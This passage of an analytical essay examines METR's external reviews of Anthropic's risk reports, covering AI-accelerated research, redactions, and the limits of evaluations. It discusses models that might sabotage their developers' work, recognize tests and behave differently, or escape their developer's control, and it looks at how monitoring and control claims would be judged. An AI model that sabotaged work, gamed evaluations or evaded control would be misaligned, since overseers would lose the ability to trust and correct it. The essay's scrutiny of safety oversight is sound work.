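Staff impressions were again a poor guide. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned a much smaller claim, that AI helped Anthropic as much as having its staff work at four times their normal speed. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still spend most of the week waiting for a model to train.

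Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. It therefore did not concede METR's point about July. But the company had gone from "not yet" to having met the threshold in less than three months, and an outside review had appeared in between. We can't tell from the timing whether the review caused the change, because progress inside the company also continued.

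Some people at METR thought it was already clear that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra reached this conclusion after reading her colleagues' assessment alongside the company's policy. Mowshowitz was more surprised that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### What the redactions kept from readers

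Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public text contains the analysis of test scores, which by itself is compatible with almost no acceleration or with a near tripling of the pace of progress. The missing parts include METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further, which is probably what readers worried about runaway progress would most want to see.

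Outsiders can't fill the gap by watching the models that Anthropic releases. Mowshowitz notes that a reader who looked only at public models could reasonably argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration appears when unreleased models are included, and only the company and its chosen reviewers know about those in time for it to matter.

METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It also admitted, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

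Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. That is believable, because data showing exactly how AI speeds up research would also show competitors where to invest. But it means that as AI gets better at research, the best evidence of the danger becomes more valuable as a trade secret, so even an honest developer would publish less about this risk as it grew.

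Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full text. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR, called its findings serious and accepted that the redactions made its work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December in a second letter with the same title, sent the day he received the reply.

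The second request is a good test of the company's reason, because a confidential copy would not help competitors unless it leaked. To refuse, the company would need another justification, such as a fear of leaks.

### How an outside review works

METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, as a trial. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the work of Anthropic or its users in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. In the report, Anthropic described the exercise as practice for obligations that its policy might one day impose. The company chose METR as the reviewer and published METR's review together with one by its own staff.

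METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR carried out the review. On 20 August, a small METR team received an unredacted draft of the report, with the proposed redactions marked, and soon afterwards a draft of Anthropic's internal review. The team could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained and tested the models, because METR's conclusions would depend on them.

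METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately. METR completed only one interview before it published, and found no substantial inconsistency.

One of METR's questions turned up a mistake. Anthropic had first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning, which staff read for signs of trouble. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The mistake looks more like a case of structural secrecy than an attempt to mislead METR, and METR's request for details helped uncover it.

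An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. After Anthropic addressed many of the points, the final version listed 12, three of them significant. METR agreed that the risk was very low. This review was very different from the work of the Nimrod's independent adviser.

METR acknowledged that it could not verify some of the figures, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power it had used to train each model. When it published the review, METR said that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not stand up to a developer trying to game the review. It also noted that it had only critiqued Anthropic's case rather than making its own assessment of the danger.

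The terms have since improved in some ways. In spring 2026, Anthropic could still veto publication of METR's review, but did not. For the two November documents, it could only redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers when it had and whether the missing material affected the findings. METR also made its own estimate of the company's progress this time.

But Anthropic still decided which requests to grant. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. According to METR, AI developers also give it access and free computing credits, though it took no payment for the November work. A reviewer that depends on a company's goodwill for its next project has some reason to be lenient, so METR's unwelcome findings count in its favour.

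Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have ordered an external review of the whole August report, but thezvi noted shortly after publication that it had not. METR's reviews cover sections of the report, and Anthropic arranged them itself.

Power would have expected an auditor to check whether Anthropic had a procedure for assessing automated research. METR instead asked whether the reasoning was sound, which it could do because its staff build similar tests. For most readers, though, the effect may be closer to what Power described, because they can't examine the redacted evidence and must decide whether to trust the conclusion largely from METR's reputation.

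### What the frameworks ask for and what tests can show

Anthropic's report was specific enough to criticize, but most companies' frameworks don't say what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies, and the highest score was 35 percent. They found that nearly all the companies had failed to set numerical limits on risk, to name the abilities that would make them pause development, or to search systematically for unknown dangers. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would still have scored only 52 percent.

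When a company concludes that a risk is "very low" without giving a number, one reader may take this to mean one chance in a thousand and another one in a million. METR endorsed the phrase in its May review without attaching a number to it. In many other industries, regulators set a maximum acceptable chance of a fatal accident, and engineers have to argue that their design stays below it.

Stelling and colleagues graded texts, so a developer could raise its score by writing down a number it had no means of estimating. Bengio and colleagues were cautious in early 2026 partly because of this gap between what companies write and what anyone can measure. They warned that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

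Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superhuman AI for over two decades, think the developers' confidence is unreasonable for a more basic reason. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that a test can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because a model that fails a task might still succeed with better instructions, better tools or more attempts.

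This is a problem for new laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, including a model escaping its developer's control. Staff can test the model in many situations, but good behaviour in all of them doesn't show that it would behave well in a situation they couldn't stage. In a second 2024 paper, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to state the assumptions behind their tests, and to stop development if they can't justify them. METR made a mild version of the same demand when it complained that Anthropic had not argued for using AI research as an early warning.

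Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's best-known figures, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare current AI safety work to alchemy, and argue that methods developed on weaker systems would have to work the first time on one powerful enough to kill everybody. Treating a hundred harmless models as evidence about such a system is an example of Clarke's apparent affinity, like treating storm evacuations as evidence about nuclear ones.

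MIRI's objection is weaker for models with modest abilities. A model that makes clear errors on most tasks lasting more than an hour isn't going to run a research laboratory, whatever tools it has, and METR relied on this kind of reasoning in 2025. Engineers in other fields also accept evidence short of proof, but aviation regulators can check their estimates against decades of crashes, and nobody has such a record for AI systems that can do research. The objection therefore gets stronger as models improve, and by the time of the February report it was becoming harder to argue that models were too weak to be dangerous.

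### Assessments that changed a decision

If risk assessments were only for show, they should rarely lead a company to do anything burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and with classifiers against biological weapons, because its staff could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone trying to make one, though they had not shown that it would. OpenAI made a similar choice about GPT-5.3-Codex and cybersecurity.

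In the Opus 4 decision, the company acted cautiously under uncertainty, although the classifiers did not reach the contractors' platforms until April 2026.

Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave only selected organizations access for defensive work. Withholding a product costs revenue, although a developer may gain some prestige from a model it calls too dangerous to release publicly.

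By late November, Anthropic had also decided to pause the release of its next frontier model. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), David Reed, an MP, mentions the decision in a question to the Foreign Office, and the minister replies in general terms about British engagement with the United States. Neither gives a reason for the pause, so the exchange is not evidence that a risk assessment caused it.

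The August report contains other admissions that could hurt Anthropic. The company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also listed ways its own argument might fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than its staff believe. The report includes a critique by Claude, an odd choice of reviewer for a report on whether Claude can be trusted, but readers can easily discount that critique.

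After reading the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that his earlier scepticism had been wrong. He had expected Anthropic to have made mistakes at least as bad as those it described, but not to disclose them publicly.

He changed his mind about the value of publishing such reports, but he has not become more relaxed about the danger. In November he thought METR's findings made the situation look grim. A report can be candid and informative and still support a worrying conclusion, which readers will miss if they judge it by how reassured they feel.

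### When the company can no longer say that the model is too weak

Clarke's theory suggests that organizations will give their firmest assurances about the dangers they know least. The February report partly fits this, since Anthropic called the risk from automated research "very low" mainly on the basis of 16 opinions. But Anthropic became less confident as its tests became less informative, which is the opposite of what happens with a fantasy document. Alyeska's planners, for example, did not become less sure of recovering 100,000 barrels as tanker traffic continued.

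Another difference from Clarke's cases is that Alyeska claimed it could control a large spill, whereas Anthropic's main claim about automated research was that the model couldn't yet cause the problem. Outsiders can test a claim like Anthropic's against what the model does, as METR did, and it can be true even if nobody knows how to control a stronger model.

A developer can't make that argument once its models speed up research dramatically. It then has to claim that its monitoring, security and staff can manage them, although it has no experience of managing systems that powerful. Its report would be about the kind of event that Clarke studied. The warning signs would be the same as in Prince William Sound, including favourable conditions assumed throughout, safeguards that nobody has tested under strain, and a required estimate of the remaining risk with no evidence to support it.

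Under Anthropic's November statement, heavily redacted reports on models past the threshold need an external review, and METR's November assessment was already heavily redacted. The next reviewer will probably have to judge an argument about control, and will need to know which of its assumptions anyone has tried to break.
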